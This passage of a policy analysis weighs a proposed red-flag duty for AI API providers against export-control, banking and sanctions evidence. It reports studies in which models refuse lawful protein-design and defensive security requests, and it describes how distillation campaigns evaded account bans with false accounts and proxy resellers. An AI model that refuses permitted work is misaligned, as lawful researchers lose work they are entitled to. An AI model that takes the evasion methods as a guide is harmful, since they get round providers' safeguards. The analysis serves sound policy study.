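The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises with inflation and was $374,474 in BIS's 2025 charging letter to Alpha and Omega. At that level, the fixed sum is the maximum for any transaction worth less than $187,237. TE's shipments averaged about $22,000, so it could owe more than three times the value of its goods.

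API accounts are often much cheaper. Suppose a provider knowingly serves a customer who pays $200 a month and sends 5,000 requests in one month, all for a forbidden use. Twice the account's value for that month is only $400, so the fixed sum applies. The total penalty then depends on what counts as one violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number in the month | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
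| The account | 1 | $374,474 |
| Each day of service | 30 | $11.2 million |
| Each request | 5,000 | $1.87 billion |

If violations are counted by account, the maximum penalty equals about 156 years of the customer's payments. That would probably make a provider take notice without putting it out of business. If violations are counted by request, the provider could owe $1.87 billion over a customer who had paid it $200.

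Changing the fixed sum would matter much less than changing whether violations are counted by request or by account. If Congress cut the sum by 99 per cent, to about $3,745, the maximum penalty counted by request would still be $18.7 million, fifty times the maximum counted by account at the full sum.

BIS counted software violations in two different ways even within the Cadence case. It charged the company with one violation for each of 17 software sales to CSCC. But when three former customers kept downloading software for years after BIS had listed them, it charged one violation per customer. The second method comes closest to counting by account. The settlement does not commit BIS to either method for an API provider.

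Section 744.6 does not settle how to count violations either, because it covers both contracts and services. A provider would say that each account is one contract, while BIS could argue that each answer is a separate service. BIS might well settle for far less than the maximum, but a provider facing a possible $1.87 billion penalty would find it hard to refuse an offer.

Counting by account has a weakness when the customer is a reseller, because one account may serve thousands of misusers. But a maximum of twice the value of a year's service rises with the size of the business. For a reseller that pays $500,000 a month, it would be $12 million.

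If failing to inquire were itself a violation, the law would also have to specify which accounts count toward the penalty. In the earlier example, 95 of the 10,095 flagged accounts belonged to misusers. A provider that ignored every flag would face a maximum penalty of $35.6 million if only the misusers' accounts counted, and $3.78 billion if all the flagged accounts did.

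## Over-compliance and who bears it

An API provider that keeps serving a customer who misuses its model may face a penalty of hundreds of thousands of dollars, but if it turns away an honest biologist, it usually loses only her fees. This gives the provider a reason to over-comply, which means refusing lawful customers or uses to avoid legal risk.

### What a refusal costs the provider

Suppose an account earns a provider $1,200 in profit a year. Call the probability of misuse *p*, the chance that a regulator discovers the misuse and penalises the provider *q*, and the penalty *F*. A provider that thinks only about money will refuse the customer when

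*p* × *q* × *F* > $1,200.

If *F* is $374,474, the fixed maximum for one export violation in 2025, and *q* is 10 per cent, serving someone who is certainly a misuser costs about $37,400 in expected penalties. The provider is financially better off refusing once *p* exceeds 3.2 per cent, which is far below a "high probability". A provider that thinks misuse is only 5 per cent likely does not have knowledge and should owe nothing, but it can't be sure that officials will read the evidence the same way after an attack.

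This calculation leaves out the benefit to the customer. Suppose the service is worth $4,800 a year more to an honest customer than she pays, and that a misuser does $37,400 of harm on average. Counting everyone's gains and losses, a provider should refuse only customers whose chance of being a misuser is above about 14 per cent. The provider instead refuses everyone between 3.2 and 14 per cent as well, although serving them would do more good than harm.

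Penalties can also be too low. If the average misuser did $1 million of harm, the provider should refuse any customer with about a 0.6 per cent or higher chance of being a misuser, but it would keep some of them. A one-sided penalty therefore causes too many refusals when it is large compared with the harm, or when honest customers lose a lot by being refused.

The penalty could easily be too large, depending on how a regulator counts violations. If the regulator counted each of a misuser's 5,000 requests as a violation, serving that misuser would cost the provider $187 million in expected penalties. The provider would then refuse any account with more than a 1 in 156,000 chance of misuse. In the earlier example, it would refuse all of the roughly 10,000 honest customers whom the classifier wrongly flagged.

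The provider could make inquiries instead of refusing, but inquiries cost money too. If an hour of an investigator's time costs $80, it is worth spending on a customer who brings in $1,200 a year, but closing the account is cheaper when the customer is a hobbyist who brings in $40. The provider would therefore call the larger customer and ban the smaller one, even though the duty would treat both alike.

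Competition limits over-compliance to some extent, because a refused customer can go to a rival. It helps less if every leading provider has the same duty and the same reasons to refuse.

### Exporters that dropped lawful customers

The best evidence from dual-use goods comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They looked at what American suppliers did after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists, matching the listing dates with a commercial database of suppliers and customers.

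For each round of listings, the economists compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after. To measure the effect on customers that BIS had not targeted, they counted only the relationships that suppliers ended with unlisted companies.

Judging by the comparison group, suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with untargeted Chinese customers than they otherwise would have, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. The two groups had not been diverging before the listings, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the change.

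Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared the other customers would pass goods on to the listed company, and that a listing may also have served as a "wake-up call" about controls still to come. The first explanation is close to the concern behind a red flag duty, since many red flags are meant to reveal diversion. But nobody knows how many of the dropped customers were diverting goods, so some of these decisions may have been correct.

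Over-compliance also hurt the suppliers. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent after the announcements, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value, and their revenue and employment declined. They did not make up for the lost customers with more sales at home or in allied countries. The $130 billion includes the effect of losing sales that BIS meant to stop, so over-compliance accounts for only part of it.

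The affected suppliers tended to be large, so the study provides little evidence about small exporters, and comparable measurements for small firms and universities are hard to find. Small exporters would be expected to refuse more often, because compliance takes up a larger share of their revenue. A compliance officer who costs $150,000 a year equals 0.015 per cent of sales for a firm that exports $1 billion a year, but 7.5 per cent for one that exports $2 million. The small firm may stop selling to a whole country rather than hire a compliance officer.

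### Banks and the boy who cried wolf

American banks must send the government a suspicious-activity report when a transaction may involve money laundering or another crime. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report, but not for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models what happens when the fine is too high. The table's values are invented but fit the model's conditions.

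| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of transactions that are laundering | 10 per cent |
| δ | Chance that the bank's signal about a transaction is right | 90 per cent |
| m | Cost of monitoring a transaction | $50 |
| c | Cost of filing a report | $100 |
| I₀ | Chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transaction | 1 per cent |
| I₁ | The same chance for a reported transaction | 41 per cent |
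| F | Fine if the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report | Varies |

A bank that monitors a transaction gets a high or low signal. With these values, 18 per cent of transactions give a high signal, and half of those are laundering, compared with 1 in 82 of those that give a low signal. The bank can tell the government that it finds a transaction suspicious, but not how suspicious. The government decides how hard to investigate by weighing the cost against the harm a prosecution would prevent.

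If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't monitor. Monitoring every transaction and reporting those with high signals costs it an average of $68 per transaction ($50 plus 18 per cent of $100). In return, it avoids fines on the 9 per cent of transactions that are laundering and give a high signal. The government would have uncovered only 1 per cent of those, so monitoring is worth its cost only if the fine is at least about $75,600.

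If the fine is too high, the bank reports low signals too. Each one it leaves unreported carries a 1 in 8,200 chance of a fine (1/82 × 1/100). Once the fine exceeds $820,000, the expected fine is more than the $100 cost of filing a report, so the bank reports everything.

Between the two limits, which Takáts calls F\* and F\*\*, the government catches 37 per cent of laundering. Above the upper limit it catches 8.2 per cent, the same as if the bank had monitored nothing. The share of reported transactions that are laundering falls from half to a tenth, which is also the share among all transactions, so the reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

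He proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would investigate more, which raises a bank's risk of being caught even if the fine stays the same.

American figures from the period fit the model. Reports rose steeply between 1996 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have changed their priorities, especially after the September 2001 attacks, so the figures don't establish that excess reports caused the decline.

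### How much of the reporting is wasted

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. *Getting to Effectiveness*, from the banks' trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, suggests that few reports lead to a follow-up from law enforcement. The banks in its survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports. Among those that kept track, the median bank heard back on 4 per cent of its reports. If that rate held for all the banks surveyed, about 1 alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

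The trade group wants lighter rules, and its figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted more than 63 million searches of its data in 2025. At the tax authority's criminal investigation branch, 88.6 per cent of new cases had a filing on the main suspect, though only 11.7 per cent began with one. Most filings therefore helped with people investigators already had another reason to look at.

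An unremarkable report can become useful years later when someone searches for a name. The crying-wolf model, in which a report is only a pointer to a suspect, leaves this out. An API provider's refusal has no such later use unless the provider records and shares it.

It is hard to measure how often investigators use a report. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that in 2023 agencies opened less than 3 per cent of a decade's reports on large cash transactions. Banks file these reports automatically for transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything is suspicious, so they show what happens to filings that involve no judgment.

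Research on Italian banks gives mixed support to the crying-wolf theory. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the years after Italy asked banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. They concluded that false reports had probably increased but missed laundering had probably declined. Regulatory pressure can evidently improve detection before it becomes strong enough to worsen it, as the model also predicts for mid-range fines.

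American regulators are considering easing pressure on banks. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule under which a bank with a proper anti-money-laundering programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. FinCEN also accepted that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction, as JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) explains.

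### When banks close accounts

An unnecessary report takes away some of an honest customer's privacy. Losing an account is much worse, and closer to being banned by an API provider. Banks call it "de-risking" when they drop a whole class of customers instead of judging each one.

The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* of 2023 identified three groups that de-risking particularly affects: small money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little business in the United States. It found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. That fits the comparison of costs above, since these customers are expensive to check and bring in little revenue. Many of the people who lose out, such as migrants sending money home, are not the banks' direct customers.

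A customer who is flagged by mistake may also be unable to correct the error. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, so a customer whose account is closed after a report may never learn what looked wrong. API providers are under no such general ban, but a provider may still withhold its reasons to avoid teaching misusers how its classifiers work.

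### Biologists and security researchers

Models already refuse many lawful requests without any red flag duty. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design requests. Each set of three requests posed the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. Refusal rates on the same requests ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across the models.

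The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as through the others. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a filter on the service rather than the model's own judgment of each request. Models that refused more were not reliably better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was best at separating the riskiest group from the harmless one, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests.

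The test used no vetted accounts, so it doesn't show how providers would treat an approved laboratory. A request in the riskiest group could also be legitimate, since someone developing an antidote needs a protein that binds to the toxin. Two providers can nevertheless treat the same biologist's work very differently, and a refusal partway through an automated pipeline stops all the later steps.

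In security research, defenders often need the same words that attackers use. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were lawful, but models refused 12.2 per cent of them. The refusal rate was 34.3 per cent for requests about analysing malware and 43.8 per cent for requests about making systems harder to attack.

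Models refused 21.8 per cent of the students' requests that mentioned having authorisation and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. The models dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so today's rates may be quite different. But the result shows how an honest explanation can count against a customer if attackers often give the same one.

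*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the stated purpose, since malicious users can lie about it. One of its five criteria is how often legitimate users make such a request. That would help with common defensive work, but not with a tester's rare and dangerous request that the client has approved, which is why the investigator in the Northmoor example called the client.

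A low overall rate of wrong refusals can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Anthropic's newer classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 came from biologists and all the wrong refusals fell on them. The overall rate would still be 0.05 per cent, but half of the biologists' requests would be refused.

Government pressure can add to such refusals, as it did when Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

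### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

A provider that can't tell which customers are dangerous may turn to something easier to check, such as nationality. Suppose 1 in 100,000 customers misused a model on average, and citizens of one country were ten times as likely to do so, or 1 in 10,000. A provider that refused all of that country's citizens would turn away 9,999 honest people for each misuser, and would still miss every misuser from elsewhere. If it instead refused everyone its classifier flagged, it would turn away about 105 honest people for each misuser.

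Refusing customers because of their nationality remains tempting because export law already uses nationality, and such a refusal is easy to defend to an export regulator. Employers have over-complied in this way. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers. The case shows that a law can penalise over-compliance too, but that law covers employment and not sales of API access. The settlement was also slightly less than the maximum penalty for a single export violation.

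In the June 2026 shutdown, Americans lost access under an order against foreigners because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality. Anthropic had no narrower way to obey, so this was not ordinary over-compliance. A provider under a red flag duty could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it suspects one user of a reseller that sends no user codes, its only option is to cut off the whole reseller, including all of its honest users.

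Better data on nationality would have spared the Americans but still left the foreign customers cut off. Those customers may now hesitate to depend on American models. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe a Chinese company's release of an open model the day after the order as a response to it. The company may have used the order in its marketing, but it must have built the model earlier. Neither article measures how many customers left.

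### Red flags or identity checks for everyone

Supporters of a red flag duty can reply that checking everybody's identity would burden far more people. A rough count of the hours initially supports them. If a provider with 10 million customers put each through a five-minute identity check, the customers would spend about 833,000 hours in total. If it instead questioned the 10,000 honest customers its classifier flagged, and each spent three hours answering, they would spend 30,000 hours.

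But customers need to prove their identity only once, while the classifier keeps flagging people. If it flagged a fresh 10,000 honest customers every month, they would spend 360,000 hours a year, and by the third year their total would exceed the hours spent on identity checks. Flagging also compares worse if the provider bans people without asking. If 1 customer in 200 could not or would not prove who they were, identity checks would exclude 50,000 people. Banning 10,000 a month would exclude more than that within six months.

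The reply therefore depends on providers inquiring before they refuse. The export evidence gives reason to doubt that they would. A US exporter that has seen no red flag may generally rely on what its customer says, yet suppliers dropped many customers that BIS had never targeted. Exporters can be liable for selling to a listed company even without knowledge, and fear of that liability probably explains part of this. A duty based strictly on knowledge might lead to fewer such refusals. Evidence from banks can't settle the question, because banks must also identify their customers and report suspicions.

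The two approaches also burden different people. Identity checks slightly inconvenience almost everyone and are hardest on people without the right documents. Red flag duties repeatedly burden virologists, security testers and others whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Many of them would be better off proving once who they are and what they do, as long as the provider took that into account the next time its classifier flagged them.

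## How buyers evade controls

Honest customers usually have to accept a refusal, but determined misusers can look for another way to get access. If most misusers succeed, a red flag duty burdens honest customers for little benefit. Researchers have measured how buyers evaded controls on military components for Russia and advanced chips for China, and in 2026 Anthropic published comparable figures for access to its models.

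### Western parts in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned exports to Russia of goods that could help its army, such as microelectronics and navigation equipment. Ito (2026), in *EU’s Export Embargoes on Russia*, used United Nations trade statistics for 2019 to 2024 to compare embargoed goods with other goods, and Russia with other destinations, before and after the invasion. The embargo cut the EU's direct exports of the embargoed goods to Russia by 73 per cent, and by 93 per cent for the items most useful in weapons.

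Direct EU exports of the embargoed goods to Russia fell by about $20 billion in 2022, but China, India, Turkey and countries around the Caspian Sea sold Russia more of the same kinds of goods. These increases offset about half of the drop that year and almost all of it in 2023.

Some of this trade was evasion of the embargo, such as a dealer in Kazakhstan buying German electronics and selling them on to Russia, and some was substitution, such as a Chinese factory selling Russia its own electronics, which doesn't evade the embargo. GI ACE, an anti-corruption research programme, points out that EU exports to Russia's neighbours rose sharply after 2022, and that many of these countries then shipped much more to Russia. That suggests re-exporting, but it doesn't show that the same goods went on to Russia.

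Ito checked, product by product, whether countries that bought more from the EU also sold more to Russia. Ito found limited evidence of re-exporting, and substitution explained more of the recovery. This matters for a red flag duty because a European seller might notice a suspicious dealer in Kazakhstan but has no part in a Chinese factory's sale to Russia.

An early study by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development also found that rerouted goods amounted to a small fraction of the fall in direct exports, according to Global Trade Review's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs*. But Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, in *Escaping Protectionism*, used Russian customs records of individual transactions and found that substantial imports from sanctioning countries had arrived through third countries.

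These findings can be reconciled, because an American company's chip that is made in Malaysia and reaches Russia through Hong Kong never appears in EU export statistics. The Kyiv School of Economics, which counted by company instead, estimated that Russia imported $8.77 billion of goods its military needed in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions (The Moscow Times, 2024). Companies headquartered in the sanctioning countries accounted for at least 43.9 per cent of that, or about $3.9 billion.

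*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that Russian import prices jumped by 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022. That figure covers all imports, so the mark-up on smuggled parts may differ. If weapons makers paid the same increase, $1,000 of components would have cost them $1,157, which is unlikely to stop a country at war. Non-sanctioning countries fully replaced the lost supply of two thirds of the strategic products.

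Some of the rerouted orders must have looked odd. Western sales of computers to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by more than sales to Russia fell. This resembles BIS's red flag about an order of parts for a hundred machines in a country that has two. But each exporter saw only its own orders, and the overall surge became clear only when economists added them up. Trade statistics also leave out refused orders, so nobody can tell from them how many exporters noticed a red flag and dropped the sale.

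### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90 per cent range around this central estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted. The researchers discounted this figure because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. They assumed that known cases represent about a quarter of the total, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

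The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gives an estimate of 700,000 chips. Reporters can find these dealers because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000.

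Buyers pay considerably more for smuggled chips. In one case that Epoch AI lists, chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the mark-up was 28 per cent.

### Who noticed the red flags

The largest prosecution began in early 2026, when the Justice Department charged several people at the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI's account of the indictment says they sent $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to a company that was passing them on to China. According to prosecutors, that company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. BIS's 2025 chip guidance includes a very similar red flag, for data centres that cannot confirm they can run the servers.

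BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public, so investigators caught this case. But prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers had already reached China. The seller's own checks were poorly placed to catch the diversion because the people accused of it worked there. Cadence had a similar problem when sales staff hid a customer's identity from their colleagues.

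The warning sign was more obvious in a 2025 case, where the buyer of 400 Nvidia chips was, on paper, a company called Janford Realtor. An estate agency has little use for hundreds of AI chips. Prosecutors have also won convictions, including a guilty plea from the Texas company Hao Global over a scheme that involved 1,776 chips, according to Epoch AI.

In another case, an order worth $120 million for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Engineers on such a visit have a good opportunity to notice red flags, but only if someone has asked them to look.

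Sellers can sometimes check where chips are after delivery. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Bloomberg made the gap public. The missing chips may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may include people with ties to China.

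C4ADS also searched public procurement records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, through suppliers without credentials. That is tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate, but the sellers' compliance staff could have searched the same records.

*AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes two cases from March 2026 that involved shell companies, intermediaries in Southeast Asia and fake compliance audits. Fake audits are a particular problem for a red flag duty, because an honest seller may resolve its doubts by relying on an audit that the smugglers staged.

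### Copying models through false accounts

The best-documented evasion of API controls is unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to its models in China, but it traced about 24,000 false accounts to three Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the more than 16 million exchanges on those accounts to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

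Anthropic then made a larger accusation, telling American senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, dates this activity to between 22 April and 5 June 2026. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute.

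Despite the large totals, each account may have looked unremarkable. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send. The traffic was probably uneven, but a provider that looked only for unusually heavy accounts could have missed much of it.

Anthropic noticed the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Many prompts, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, were harmless individually, but variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

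Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Proxy services resold access through large networks of accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that no company sees the whole campaign if the requests go through several providers. Amazon's cloud business, for example, promises customers that it will not share their prompts or answers with the companies that made the models. Routing services that connect customers to many models can replace the customer's credentials with their own.

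Small-scale copying is even harder to notice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers in Shanghai who selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. One ordinary account could collect that many answers in a few weeks.

### The September advisory

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The six are the four companies that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, and they describe it as the core of the companies' development strategy.

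They recommend that American providers do three things:

- look for suspicious accounts and behaviour, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers
- share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

The second recommendation could seriously harm honest customers. If a provider quietly made its answers worse, a wrongly suspected engineer might use them to build something. A customer who is refused at least knows it and can complain or go elsewhere.

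The advisory is also weak evidence of how much the copying helped. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released the original R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. CNAS, which considers the copying a serious threat, says measuring its effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied material. No outsider has the data to do that. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees copying as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

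### Is copying by this route theft?

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no concrete commitments.

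Some Western lawyers also doubt that distillation is theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current law. Distillation often breaks the provider's terms of service, but if every such breach counted as theft, almost anything would. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright. Even IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, though it calls distillation theft and recommends sanctions, says that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

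The lawyers have the stronger argument. However, the Chinese ministry's defence of distillation as a technique does not rebut the accusation that companies used false accounts to get access they had been refused, which is deceptive whether or not anyone owns the models' answers.

A red flag duty copied from export law would apply to forbidden uses and users, not to theft. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, so a provider certain that a customer was copying its model would usually have no duty under export law to stop serving them.

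### Closing an account and opening another

Unlike a seller of goods, an API provider can see what a customer keeps doing and cut off access at once. Nvidia can't switch off a smuggled chip by closing the buyer's account, and the chip may run for years. But an API provider can't recall the answers it has already given. Those answers are what someone copying a model wants, so a ban only stops them from getting more.

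Accounts are also much easier to replace than chip suppliers. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. A chip smuggler who loses a supplier has to find another willing to sell millions of dollars' worth of servers.

The sooner a ban comes, the more it costs the evader. If a replacement account costs $5 and the provider bans each account after 1,000 exchanges, replacing accounts adds half a cent to the cost of each exchange. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That is about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At $10 per million tokens, each exchange would cost between 9 and 25 cents, so the bans would raise the evader's costs by only 2 to 5 per cent.

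If the provider banned each account after 50 exchanges instead, replacing accounts would add 10 cents to each exchange and raise the buyer's costs by 40 to 107 per cent, similar to the mark-ups on smuggled chips. The prices for accounts and tokens are invented, but the replacement cost per exchange always rises as bans come sooner. However, a provider that acts after 50 exchanges has less evidence and will ban more honest customers.

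These campaigns were also an unusually favourable test of voluntary monitoring. A provider has a strong reason to stop a competitor from copying its model, since copying could cost it far more than the accounts bring in. It loses much less when a customer uses the model to defraud strangers, so it may monitor for fraud less closely without a legal incentive.

### Moving to an open-weight model

A customer can also leave the provider and use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If they run it on their own computers, no API provider monitors their requests. The original seller then has no transaction in which to notice a red flag, just as when Russia buys from a Chinese factory.

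The best open-weight models now trail the frontier by only a few months. SCSP compares scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 163, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 158. The best American model scored about 142 in January 2025, so the frontier gained about 21 points in the 17 months before Fable 5 came out in June 2026. At that rate, a five-point gap is about four months of progress.

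Both companies have released newer models since, and the gap changes with each release. By SCSP's approximate figures, it shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. An average over many tests can also hide a larger gap in one ability, such as hacking.

Copying may help keep the gap small. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites research suggesting that abilities taken from American models spread to other Chinese developers through open-weight releases. Someone could then benefit from companies' false accounts without ever opening one.

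Buyers who switch to an open-weight model can still face supervision, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people pay a hosting company to run them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer open-weight models from Chinese developers, according to CNAS. These companies sell access to a running model, so a duty on API providers could apply to them too. It would not apply to people who have enough chips to run the models themselves, and it would be hard to apply to hosts abroad.

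### Stopping evasion or making it dearer

Controls that fail to stop buyers can still make them pay more or wait longer. The economist Dmitry Nekrasov, quoted in JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve*, argues that sanctions on Russia can only raise the cost of trade. The evidence mostly supports him. Russia's imports of military goods recovered to within 10 per cent of their earlier level in less than two years, though at higher prices. Chips kept reaching China even as BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over a year, according to Fortune (2026). But if Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggling still supplied only about a third of China's AI computing power, and buyers would not pay double for chips they could easily get elsewhere.

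Good evidence shows that banning a well-funded company from an API does not stop it from returning. No one has published what those companies paid for replacement accounts, so the claim that bans raise costs is an inference.

Higher costs deter some misusers more than others. If a scammer spends 15 cents on each AI-written conversation and takes in 20 cents, an extra 10 cents turns the profit into a loss. A missile programme or a state hacking group would pay the extra. But the scammer can probably manage with an older open-weight model, while the hacking group may want abilities that only the newest models have. Even a four-month delay in getting those models would give defenders time to find and fix some of the weaknesses the group hoped to use.

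## What a duty for API providers would have to specify

A red flag duty could be a short rule about weapons that binds a few companies, or it could require every business that resells a model to check its customers and report suspicious ones. Export law doesn't settle which, so a legislature would have to decide whom the duty binds, what triggers it and what happens when an inquiry fails. Constitutional, privacy and antitrust law would limit its options.

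### Which companies

A legislature could limit the duty to the most capable models, since providers of models too weak to help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack would have little to investigate. Capability is hard to measure, so laws tend to use the amount of training computation as a proxy. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

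*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a threshold of this kind for companies that rent out computing power. The company would verify a customer's identity and owners as their total use approached the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4, which was then among the most advanced. It could calculate that total from the chip-hours on its bills, without looking at the customer's data. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would have affected only a few customers, all of whom could afford them.

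Egan and Heim's scheme relies on frontier models being expensive to train, and it leaves out the use of finished models. Misusing an API can be cheap, because a few dollars' worth of answers might be enough to help someone make a weapon. A law for API providers could therefore use computing power to identify which models matter, but not which customers.

An exemption for small providers would spare firms that can't afford a compliance department. But misusers would then know which providers to use, particularly if a small provider hosts an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier. Lighter paperwork for small firms would be safer than a full exemption.

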